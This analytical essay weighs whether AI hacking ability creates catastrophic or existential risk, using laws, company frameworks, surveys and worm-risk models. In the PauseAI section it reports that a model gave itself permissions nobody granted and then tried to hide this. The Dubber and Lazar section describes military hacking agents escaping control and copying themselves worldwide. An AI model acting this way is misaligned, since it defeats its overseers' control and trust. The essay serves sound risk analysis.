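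European technology companies took up the argument in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Alexandru Voica, head of policy at the AI company Synthesia, wanted people to spend more time making existing rules and standards work at scale. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, said that many doom scenarios, including those from the AI companies, ignore how hackers behave and what they can do, according to a Politico report cited in enikos.gr's *AI* (2026). He told the Financial Times, for example, that most attackers will not pay to develop zero-days if they can get in for free by tricking someone into giving up a password. He made an exception for the leading states, which he suspects of stockpiling their best exploits.

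Hutchins's point bears on how likely the worst attacks are, but the distraction argument does not, since a warning can be both distracting and true. It is also hard to find evidence that anyone has neglected a water plant because of an argument about extinction. Alarm may even help, since Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing because it feared what the model could do. The distraction argument works better as advice about priorities, because a water company needs the same backups and manual controls whether the worst case is a week without water or something much worse.

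### Amodei's comparison with biology

Amodei, the head of the company that built Mythos Preview, also ranks cyberattacks below biological attacks. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he gives two reasons for concentrating on biology. He says cyberattacks are "much less likely to kill people" and would certainly not kill on the scale of a biological attack, which he thinks could kill millions or more. He also thinks defence has a better chance of keeping up with attack in computing, if people invest in it properly.

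He explains that a disease spreads by itself, but people have to detect it and then organise vaccines and treatment for huge populations, so much of the harm happens before help arrives. A worm also spreads by itself, but a patch can follow it almost as quickly to any machine that can accept one.

Amodei expects AI-led cyberattacks to become a serious and unprecedented threat to computer systems around the world. He also says people should probably worry substantially more about AI being used to seize power than about small groups using it for destruction, so his ranking of weapons by likely deaths doesn't cover everything hacking might contribute to.

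The essay came out three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and he might have ranked the two differently afterwards. But when he warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called even that idea "far-fetched".

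### The economic case for acting

Losses short of extinction can still justify a large effort to prevent them. *Who Pays?*, an analysis by Surnow, a research intern at CSIS, gives examples. A data breach cost the credit company Equifax $221.5 million in the short term, at least $575 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Surnow thinks AI could multiply such losses, with costs reaching the billions when one attack disrupts many companies.

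She expects small companies and foreign ones to suffer most. Large companies are attractive targets, but they can afford good security and have had better access to the strongest models. Even after Anthropic widened access to Mythos, only about 200 organisations could use it. The International Monetary Fund is similarly concerned about poorer countries. It also warned that losses from an extreme incident could leave financial firms short of funding or even insolvent, according to diena.lt's *TVF įspėja apie „neišvengiamas“ DI keliamas grėsmes*. The IMF expects attackers will inevitably get past some defences, so it wants firms to limit how far an incident spreads and to recover quickly.

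Rushing to fix software flaws can cause disruption even when nobody attacks. In November 2026, outages blocked Microsoft email in 70 countries, halted air traffic across the United States and disrupted a classified network at the National Security Agency. American officials blamed the rush to update software, Antena 3 reported. AI had helped people find flaws faster than they could safely fix them.

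The danger can justify large spending on prevention even if the risk of extinction is zero. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a one in ten chance each year of an attack that costs $100 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so a programme that halved the chance would be worth up to $5 billion a year, before counting any lives it saved.

### What laws and companies count as catastrophic

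Lawmakers and AI companies have set the level of harm that requires precautions far below extinction. In each of their documents, either the human harm or the financial harm is enough on its own to meet the threshold.

| Document | Term | Human harm | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
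| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Critical harm | Death or serious injury of 100 or more people | At least $1 billion in damages |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |

New York has since amended its act to bring it closer to California's. Both states set money thresholds at least a hundred times lower than OpenAI's.

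Besides its numerical thresholds, California's definition requires that the harm come from a single incident, and it counts a cyberattack only if the AI system carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a ransomware gang closely directed an AI model and did $2 billion of damage, the attack would seem to fall outside that clause. In many of the attacks that worry Lee, people are likewise in charge, and AI makes the attacks faster and better.

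The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also rates what a model can do. A model is "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI worries that one person or group with such a model could hack military or industrial systems and cause a catastrophe.

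In August 2026 OpenAI slowed parts of the work on its next model and strengthened the security around it. Its tests had not ruled out that the model was approaching the Critical level, according to the Israeli news site ynet. OpenAI rated the model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical in September. The rating is a judgement about capability and does not mean that OpenAI expects an attack on that scale. It also depends heavily on which systems count as well defended. For example, the later GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating, although OpenAI said the model had not broken into a fully protected target.

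Anthropic's 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards for the company's own models, has no comparable threshold for hacking. Amodei's two reasons would explain the omission, since a policy aimed at the deadliest misuse would start with biology. In the essay, he writes that the risk of biological weapons led Anthropic to put Claude Opus 4 and several later models under stricter protections. Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but it did so at its own discretion, and the policy has no fixed level against which outsiders could check that decision.

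### What experts and investors expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own area, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

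On average, the experts gave "weapons and cyberattacks" a 21% chance (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks. With practical and cost-effective measures, the average fell to 12%. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list of 24, more chose this category than any other, though only 26.8% did.

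There is no separate figure for cyberattacks. The 21% also covers biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons, any of which might account for most of it. The figure also doesn't show how many of the experts were thinking of deaths. A million deaths and $100 billion are equivalent only if a life is worth $100,000, which is far less than rich countries' governments usually assume. A cyberattack would probably cause $100 billion in damage long before it killed a million people.

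Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Their panel consisted of risk specialists with no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Earlier forecasting tournaments set a much higher bar of 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The tournaments asked different people a different question, so the gap doesn't show exactly how quickly the probability falls as the harm grows, but it does show that treating the 21% as a chance of anything close to extinction would be misleading. The panel's last survey round also ended months before Mythos Preview, so the panel could not take it into account.

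In August 2026, more than 100 firms, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter warning that a wave of advanced attacks on hospitals, water systems and internet infrastructure could come within months. They said that AI agents might, in some cases, carry out in minutes an attack that once took days or weeks. ynet reports that they asked governments to fund and coordinate defence, and asked AI developers to give vetted defenders early access to their best models during major attacks. Meta and xAI did not sign. The harms at issue were disrupted services, economic damage and physical injury, which are enough to justify the requests without invoking extinction.

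In *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*, Attar and Habib (2026) wrote on 13 November that the investment firm Bridgewater was managing money on the basis of a "one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within the next year". They argue that attackers need only one serious flaw, so defenders have to fix them all. They also say that zero-day exploits have roughly doubled since the first open models with real hacking ability came out, and that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation has fallen from a month to 11 days.

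These trends are reasons to expect more attacks, but they do not by themselves justify the one-in-three estimate. The estimate is also hard to test, because "economically destabilizing" could mean a bad week for the markets or a recession. According to MarketWatch's *Here's the precise moment when cyberattacks started increasing exponentially* (2026), Bridgewater traced the surge to the release of GLM 5.3, a powerful Chinese model. The surge began when the model was released, but it may have had other causes, especially since several companies released stronger models that year.

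Other insiders expect frequent disruption but doubt that it would spread far. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that both AI's promoters and its fiercest critics expect cyber disruptions to become routine. Axios interviewed more than 50 people in government, business and security, and they did not see a large catastrophe as inevitable. According to Inc. Russia's summary of their views, an attack that blacked out a whole region would probably have to come from a state, and the damage might stay within that region because America's power companies are separate and number in the thousands. One security leader in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* expects "the big one" to hit a few targets or a single industry, because an attacker would waste its best tools by using them on everything.

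Many of the people giving these warnings have money at stake. AI companies sell both the models that create the need for defence and tools to provide it, and their recommendations include early access to those models. Surnow notes that Anthropic's valuation and the share prices of several security companies rose after the announcement of Project Glasswing. Lee sells protection for the industrial equipment he warns is at risk. Bridgewater, which managed $102.4 billion at the end of 2025, has a reason to get its estimate right, but it may also profit if other investors share its fears.

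Hutchins is especially critical of security vendors. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he rejects their claims that AI has only now brought attacks to "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. He points out that worms have spread without human help since 1988, and none of the defences he recommends needs AI.

A warning can be true even if the speaker has a financial interest in it, but evidence that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. For example, Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, found that AI ran none of the extortion attacks it tracked, although the opposite finding would have made its services easier to sell.

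### Is a billion dollars a catastrophe?

Critics can object that a $1 billion threshold for "catastrophic" is too low. The Equifax breach cost more than that and, as far as anyone knows, killed no one. Lukosiute and colleagues' central estimate is that cybercrime costs the world about $1 billion every 18 hours. Saeri and colleagues raised their survey's financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after finding in testing that some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage each year. If the word covers losses that the world absorbs several times a year, people may stop paying attention to it, or may assume that a legal finding of "catastrophic risk" refers to the end of civilisation.

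The reply is that a legal threshold serves a different purpose. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. These duties cost developers fairly little, and they are useful only if they apply well before the worst case. A law that took effect only after a million deaths would be too late to help the 50 people, or the 50,000, whom an earlier warning might have saved. The condition that the AI must have acted without meaningful oversight also excludes most familiar billion-dollar losses, including the Equifax breach.

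This is a good defence of the law, but a weaker defence of its use of the word "catastrophic". California could have called the same threshold "serious harm" and imposed the same duties. Under the current wording, a company can truthfully report a catastrophic risk from a cyberattack when it means a single incident that causes $1 billion of property damage and no deaths.

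## The case that AI hacking ability makes other existential risks more likely

A cyberattack that kills few or no people could still raise the chance of human extinction. It might push two nuclear powers closer to war, or let a terrorist group steal an AI model that can explain how to make a pathogen. People who call AI hacking ability a risk factor are concerned about indirect effects like these, and they can accept most of what the sceptics say about power cuts and ransomware.

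### Measuring a risk factor

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes existential risks from risk factors. He defines an existential risk as one "that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum). An engineered pandemic might destroy that potential directly. Ord treats war between great powers as a risk factor because it could make several direct risks worse at once.

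He took the idea from public health. Researchers there sort illness by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks, but they also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking is not a disease, yet it contributes to many diseases, and researchers can estimate by how much. Ord wants to ask the same question about existential risk, by comparing the world as it is with a world that lacks the factor:

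Contribution of a factor = P(existential catastrophe as things are) − P(existential catastrophe without the factor)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nuclear war would pose a 0.1% existential risk per decade if AI could not hack, and that AI hacking ability makes nuclear war 20% more likely. The risk would rise to 0.12%, an increase of 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. That is small, but it is 800 times the one-in-4-million figure that a sceptic's invented probabilities gave for the direct chain from a software flaw to extinction. These numbers are not evidence of the actual risks, but they illustrate how someone could reject the direct chain and still leave most of the risk unaddressed.

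The example also assumes that hacking affects only how often wars start. The 0.1% could come from a 2% chance of nuclear war per decade and a 5% chance that such a war leads to extinction or permanent collapse. Hacking raises the 2% to 2.4%. If attacks on power grids and hospitals also made recovery harder, and so raised the 5% to 6%, the total would be 0.144%. Hacking would then add 0.044 percentage points instead of 0.02.

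Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Over a century, 0.02 percentage points per decade comes to about 0.2 points, slightly more than 1% of that total. His estimate is a personal judgement that covers every hazard, so we can't infer from it how much hacking adds.

### Many small failures

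Most writing about AI and extinction imagines a superintelligent system causing a sudden catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the decisive hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The paper also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes many smaller harms that gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

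She illustrates this with an imagined scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Hackers have taken over huge numbers of household devices and use them in increasingly sophisticated attacks on power grids and communications.

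Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too divided to cooperate on restoring order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

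This is a detailed version of the common-cause problem that weakens the sceptics' multiplication, with a failing society in place of a world war.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread, but not to expect a permanent collapse, and the world did recover from the pandemic's disruption. Her scenario ends with irreversible collapse as a serious possibility, but she gives no probability for it.

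Ord's measure raises another difficulty. If society had become so fragile that any large shock would make it collapse, preventing a cyberattack would barely reduce the risk, because a financial crash or a drought might cause the collapse a year later. Hacking would then matter mainly through the years of smaller attacks that helped make society fragile, and much less as the final trigger.

### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

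Bales (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, breaks a similar argument into three claims in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. The first is that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, including cyberattacks. The second is that these harms will interact and do much more damage together than they would separately. The third is that the combined damage will cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

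The argument does not begin with a superintelligence. Bales assumes that power remains spread among many governments and companies, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds an AI with limitless ambitions. The second claim carries most of the weight. Its main support is that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with others, and the article gives four ways this could happen:

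- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments.
- Responding to repeated harms could use up money, staff and public patience.
- Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and so have little reason to stop it.
- Disinformation could keep people from agreeing on what the problem is.

Hacking fits best under the second. If small groups could launch disruptive attacks whenever they liked, governments would have to spend heavily on stopping them, leaving less for everything else. Bales compares this with the British health system during COVID-19, which had little spare capacity at the worst moments. Hackers might also steal the knowledge needed to make weapons that AI helped design.

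A weakened society could then suffer an existential catastrophe in several ways. A few people or countries might gain lasting control over everyone else, or competition might lead governments and companies to hand most decisions to AI systems that nobody can steer. An AI trying to take power would also meet less resistance. In a footnote, Bales adds that such a society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war, which closely matches Ord's idea of a risk factor.

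Bales compares the exercise to the work of NASA engineers, who study any plausible way a mission might fail without first showing that it will happen. Bales deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI helps cyber defence more than attack, as well as interactions that reduce harm, such as a dramatic accident leading to better regulation. These omissions make sense in a search for the worst cases, but they mean the article cannot show whether AI hacking ability raises existential risk on balance.

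### Military hacking agents that escape control

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by its director Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues. It sorted the risks into malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems escaping control. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) complain that this overview and later ones offered little more than conjecture about how people would lose control of AI. They try to describe a specific way it could happen, through AI agents that armed forces build to plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own.

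They use the legal scholar Richard Posner's definition of catastrophe: "events of low or unknown probability that if they occur inflict enormous losses". Posner puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of his scale. An event could therefore meet the definition without coming close to threatening humanity's survival.

Their argument has five steps:

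1. AI tools can already do nearly every stage of a cyberattack separately. Developers still have to combine them into one agent that works reliably without people.
2. Governments build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening those services gives them power over an enemy. A small state without nuclear weapons might want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government.
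3. Fear of falling behind leads governments to use the agents before testing them properly.
4. An agent escapes control, either after its owners deploy it or while they are still developing it, and spreads copies of itself across computers around the world.
5. Defenders can never be sure that they have found every copy. Attacks on essential services could continue until engineers rebuild large parts of the world's telecommunications networks.

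The first step looks stronger now than it did in 2025. Dubber and Lazar thought their case was weakest on whether AI could make decisions independently during the last stage of an attack. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, which no earlier model had done. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, newer models have taken over a hardened simulated network, although nobody was defending it.

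The fourth step is harder because a large AI model needs powerful computers, and running it in pieces on distant machines is slow and takes a lot of network capacity. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge this but call it an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. In response to people who expect the traffic to expose the copies, they cite thefts in which hackers moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations without anyone noticing in time.

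Dubber and Lazar argue that autonomous agents could do a lot of harm even if they are unreliable, since WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that could not adapt, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. The worms are good evidence that software doesn't need to be clever to spread around the world. They are weaker evidence for catastrophe in Posner's sense, because neither caused deaths on anything like the scale of the tsunami.

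Dubber and Lazar's argument adds to the direct chain an attacker that strikes repeatedly. Engineers might restore a power station in days and then lose it again the following week, which would make a long failure more likely. Some governments might also mistake another state's escaped agent for a deliberate attack, but Dubber and Lazar do not develop that possibility. They also do not estimate the probability of any step.

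### If anyone could download Mythos

PauseAI, a group campaigning to stop the development of more powerful AI systems, responded to Claude Mythos Preview the week Anthropic announced it with *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet*. PauseAI wrote that Mythos was the first model that, "if released openly, would pose a credible risk of civilisational catastrophe". In the worst case it described, attackers freeze financial systems, wipe records, disable hospitals and power grids, and manipulate military systems.

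The group's main reason is that the same open-source software runs almost everywhere. Linux, for example, runs most of the world's servers, and Mythos found flaws in it. The article says these flaws would let Mythos take complete control of a computer remotely. But PauseAI's longer analysis describes using them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control, so the attacker must already have access to the computer. That is not enough for a worm, which would need a flaw like the one in FreeBSD, and far fewer computers run FreeBSD than Linux.

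The longer analysis also mentions Anthropic's finding that Mythos discovered no new exploits in a properly configured test system with up-to-date patches. PauseAI replies that the vast majority of real systems are not set up that carefully. This is a reasonable point about how many machines would be exposed, but it doesn't show that an attacker could disable enough of them at once, or for long enough, to end a civilisation.

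Events since April have not settled the matter, partly because PauseAI does not say what it means by "openly". Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). But according to IFLScience's *Anthropic has publicly released a version of the Mythos AI*, the company described its safeguards as deliberately harsh and expected them to block some harmless requests. A model that anyone could download and run without safeguards would be a much better test of the claim.

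Such a test may come soon, since the AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Even then, a year without a disaster would be weak evidence against PauseAI's claim, because PauseAI called the risk credible but never said how large it was.

PauseAI worries even more about Mythos's successors. It expects Anthropic to use Mythos to build them, and they could inherit its faults. In tests, for instance, Mythos gave itself permissions nobody had granted and then tried to hide what it had done. This argument is about AI systems escaping human control, so it would still apply if every power grid were secure.

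### Stolen models

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) describes a July 2025 meeting at which about fifty experts discussed how well AI companies protect their models' weights. Participants said many companies had security closer to that of a university or a start-up than to what governments use for sensitive technology.

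In a paper for the meeting, Hamza Chaudry of the Future of Life Institute, which funded the report, wrote that thieves would be interested in leading models because training one cost hundreds of millions of dollars and stealing one would cost far less. He cited a RAND study that found 38 ways to steal or compromise model weights, including bribing employees, breaking into company networks and physically entering data centres. AI hacking ability would help most with breaking into networks and little with bribery.

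Someone who steals an AI model for its hacking ability also gets its other abilities, which could then be used to cause harm. Chaudry notes that criminals or terrorists could retrain a stolen model without the developer's safety filters. PauseAI cites an Anthropic test in which people used AI models to help write virology protocols. The protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. A protocol with four critical failures presumably would not work, and the older Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4.6, so the models have not improved steadily. But protocols written with later models may need less correction.

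Hackers who steal an AI model could therefore contribute to a disaster much deadlier than a blackout. A RAND study of ways that everyone might be killed found engineered disease harder to rule out than nuclear war. Attackers would still need a laboratory, the skill to use it and a way to reach isolated survivors, and a stolen model would help with only part of that.

How much risk a theft adds also depends on how soon the thief could have got a similar model legally. If a freely available model will be just as good in six months, the theft brings the danger forward by six months. The theft would do more harm if developers had agreed to keep some dangerous ability out of public models. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many participants expected stolen models to add to the dangerous capabilities even of countries with strong AI industries.

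### How large is the effect?

Almost anything can count as a risk factor if the size of its effect doesn't matter. A recession, a bad harvest or an insulting speech might each make nuclear war slightly more likely. Saying that hacking "could contribute" to extinction doesn't distinguish it from any of these.

| Source | What hacking could make worse | Size offered |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | The collapse of a society that AI has already weakened | None |
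| Bales | Society's ability to deal with other threats | None, only that the danger is plausible enough to study |
| Dubber and Lazar | Loss of control over military hacking agents | No probability, but harm at least on the scale of the 2004 tsunami |
| PauseAI | Failure of infrastructure worldwide | None, only a "credible" risk |
| Federation of American Scientists | The spread of dangerous AI models | None |

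Ord gives a method and an estimate of one in six for all existential risks combined, but that estimate cannot be used to fill the gaps in the last column.

Bales would reply that people should investigate a plausible danger before anyone can measure it, as NASA does. This is a good reason to do the research, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether to spend its next billion dollars on cyber defence or vaccines. Kasirzadeh hopes that computer simulations and better monitoring will eventually show how close a society is to a dangerous threshold, but she says much of this work remains to be done.

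There is no good estimate of how much hacking adds to other existential risks, but it cannot add more than the total size of each risk. If nuclear war carries an existential risk of 0.12% per decade, hacking cannot contribute more than 0.12 percentage points by making such a war more likely. Hacking therefore deserves the most attention where it affects a large risk through a specific mechanism. Oliver Stephenson described one such mechanism in another paper for the July 2025 meeting, also published by the Federation of American Scientists. He listed nuclear command systems among the most serious targets because an intrusion could lead to a disastrous miscalculation.

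Adding up the contributions of different factors can also mislead. Suppose a pandemic happens only if terrorists steal a model and have access to a laboratory. Removing either condition would prevent the pandemic, so Ord's measure counts the whole risk as the contribution of each. The two contributions add up to twice the actual risk.

### If defenders fix the flaws first

AI hacking ability could reduce existential risk if developers use it to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Some participants at the July 2025 meeting expected AI to help defenders fix flaws too quickly for attackers to keep up. In that case, the contribution of hacking ability would be negative on Ord's measure, at least for attacks that depend on software flaws.

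PauseAI replies that many systems may never get a patch, particularly industrial control systems and old equipment. Defenders also can't benefit from the new tools until they adopt them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, regulation, the cost of installing new systems and an overwhelming number of security alerts slow adoption. Patching also doesn't stop attackers from tricking employees into letting them in, which participants expected AI to make more common.

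Even successful patching can use up some of the capacity Bales worries about, as in the outages that American officials blamed on rushed updates in November 2026.

Whether AI hacking ability raises or lowers the risk over a decade depends partly on how long the dangerous period lasts before better software starts to lower the risk. Suppose nuclear war carries an existential risk of 0.01% a year. If hacking raises that by 20% for three years, it adds 0.006 percentage points. If better software then lowers the risk by 10% for the remaining seven years, it removes 0.007 points, so the total risk for the decade falls by 0.001 points. If the dangerous period lasts five years instead, hacking adds 0.01 points and better software removes only 0.005, so the total rises by 0.005 points.

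## Whether AI-found flaws lead to very large attacks

By mid-November 2026, people had publicly disclosed about 100,000 software flaws that year, and security researchers knew of attackers using 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. CNA's *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) attributes these figures to Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck. Some attacks go unnoticed, so the true share is higher, but attackers do not use most of the flaws that people find.

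For a flaw to lead to a very large attack, someone has to build a working exploit and want to use it. The exploit has to work on a great many computers, and the attacker has to reach them before their owners install the patch. AI models have made it easier to build exploits. How much that raises the chance of a very large attack depends on which of these steps was holding attackers back.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (July 2026), Halstead and Righetti try to quantify this risk. Both work at GovAI, and Halstead is the researcher who said in 2025 that past damage from cyberattacks didn't seem very large. Their report covers only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of computers. They chose this kind of attack partly because it seems to depend on one scarce skill, whereas spying or attacking infrastructure takes many.

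### What a destructive worm needs

The scarce skill is building what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", which has four features:

- It infects a computer without anyone clicking a link, opening an email or visiting a website.
- It lets the attacker run any program on that computer from a distance.
- It gives the attacker at least an administrator's powers, which malicious software usually needs if it is to destroy backups as well as files.
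- It works on more than 10 million systems.

The flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD and Linux fall short of this. The FreeBSD flaw seems to have the first three features, but an exploit for it probably would not work on 10 million systems.

Halstead and Righetti report that brokers who supply governments pay between $1 million and $7 million for an elite exploit. They estimate that developing one costs $100,000 to $1 million, nearly all of it for skilled people's time. They argue that if ordinary hackers could make elite exploits, so many would be for sale that the price would collapse.

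### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published several advanced exploits at once, including EternalBlue, which it had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA had built EternalBlue by 2012 and used it for spying for at least five years. The agency had warned Microsoft, which released a patch a month before the leak, but many computer owners had not installed it.

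On 12 May, a worm made by North Korean hackers, WannaCry, began to spread. It locked people's files and demanded payment, and it infected about 230,000 systems. Marcus Hutchins found a kill switch that its makers had left in by accident, and after seven hours the worm stopped locking new machines. The makers had also botched the payment system, and their accounts received only about $250,000. Hutchins suspects that WannaCry got out before they meant to release it.

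Russia released NotPetya on 27 June. Its hackers got in through accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian companies used, and they designed the worm to spread only within a victim's own network. But it spread abroad through foreign companies, such as the shipping firm Maersk, whose computers in Ukraine connected to their offices elsewhere. NotPetya infected roughly 670,000 systems, including some at Russian companies. It could infect computers that had the patch.

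Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya cost about $10 billion. They rely mainly on an academic study that found $1.8 billion of losses at eight companies and another $7.3 billion of lost revenue further down their supply chains. The study leaves out Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had three-quarters of the infections. But it may overstate the loss to society, because some customers would have bought from a competitor or waited. A cruder method, which scales up a Ukrainian minister's claim about the country's losses, gives $2.6 billion. For WannaCry, they estimate about $1 billion. The figure would be $4 billion if each infection had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, which is unlikely because NotPetya did more damage to each machine.

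They think WannaCry and NotPetya could each have caused about $100 billion of damage with modest changes to their code. WannaCry would have kept spreading without its kill switch, and NotPetya's makers could have let it spread freely. They add that the risk may be lower today because security has improved. $100 billion is about a fifth of Lukosiute and colleagues' central estimate of what cybercrime costs the world each year. The worst case counts only economic losses, not deaths or damage to physical equipment. It describes a very large attack but doesn't show that essential services would fail.

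Both big worms came from governments, even though anyone could download EternalBlue after the leak. Within about a month, someone built another worm, EternalRocks, from seven of the leaked tools, but gave it no destructive function and shut it down after it attracted press coverage. If lone hackers had been able to turn the leaked exploits into a destructive worm, some probably would have. Building such a worm therefore seems to be hard even for people who already have the exploits, at least in the few months before most owners installed the patch.

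### Who would release one, and who could

Lone hackers used to release worms quite often. In 2000, one called ILOVEYOU spread by email to about 50 million systems and corrupted documents. One of Johansmeyer's lists of costly cyberattacks includes 15 worms between 1999 and 2008, and several of their makers seem to have wanted to cause chaos or show off. Their motives weaken the sceptics' argument that attackers have no reason to cause a disaster they can't profit from. The attacks became rarer largely because worms became harder to build. Microsoft improved its email filters and, in 2004, changed how Windows XP handled updates, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%.

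Halstead and Righetti sort today's attackers into five levels. The lowest level is a hobbyist who can spend a few days and up to $1,000 on an operation. The highest level is states such as the United States, China and Russia, which can put 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion into one over several years. The table gives the two researchers' central estimates, assuming no further improvement in AI. "Willing" means the chance that at least one attacker at that level would release a data-destroying worm in a given year if able to. The last two columns give the chance that an attacker could do each part of the work with a year of effort.

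| Attacker | Estimated number | Willing | Can build an elite exploit | Can do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | About 1 million | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Individual professional hacker | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% | 0.1% | 8% |
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 100 to 1,000 | 4% | 6% | 33% |
| State with about 100 specialists, such as North Korea | 10 to 50 | 4% | 33% | 100% |
| State with about 1,000 specialists | About 5 | 3% | 95% | 100% |

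For each level, multiplying the three percentages gives the chance of an attack in a year. For the strongest states it is nearly 3%, and for individual professionals it is less than 0.01%. The chance that an attack comes from at least one of the five levels is

P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

where each p is the chance for one level. With the figures in the table this comes to about 4% a year, and almost all of it comes from states.

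If AI lets 25% of individual professionals build an elite exploit and changes nothing else, their chance rises to 1.7%, and the total rises from about 4% to about 6%. If AI also raises their ability to do the rest of the work from 8% to 50% (an invented figure), their chance rises to nearly 11% and the total to about 14%. The total therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps with the whole job. Halstead and Righetti think it might, because writing exploits and writing worms may both depend mainly on general coding ability.

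Halstead and Righetti's model treats everyone at a given level as equally able, a weakness they partly acknowledge. The 8% therefore means a one-in-twelve chance that all professional hackers could do the rest of the work. In reality, a few probably could and most couldn't, and with at least 10,000 of them, a few might be enough. Halstead and Righetti write that it might have been better to count the attackers separately. Estimates of some inputs also differ sharply. They put the willingness of ten-person teams at 4%, but the median expert they surveyed said 60% and the median forecaster said 90%.

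### The survey

They ran that small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents: 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17 respondents: only 4 experts and 13 superforecasters.

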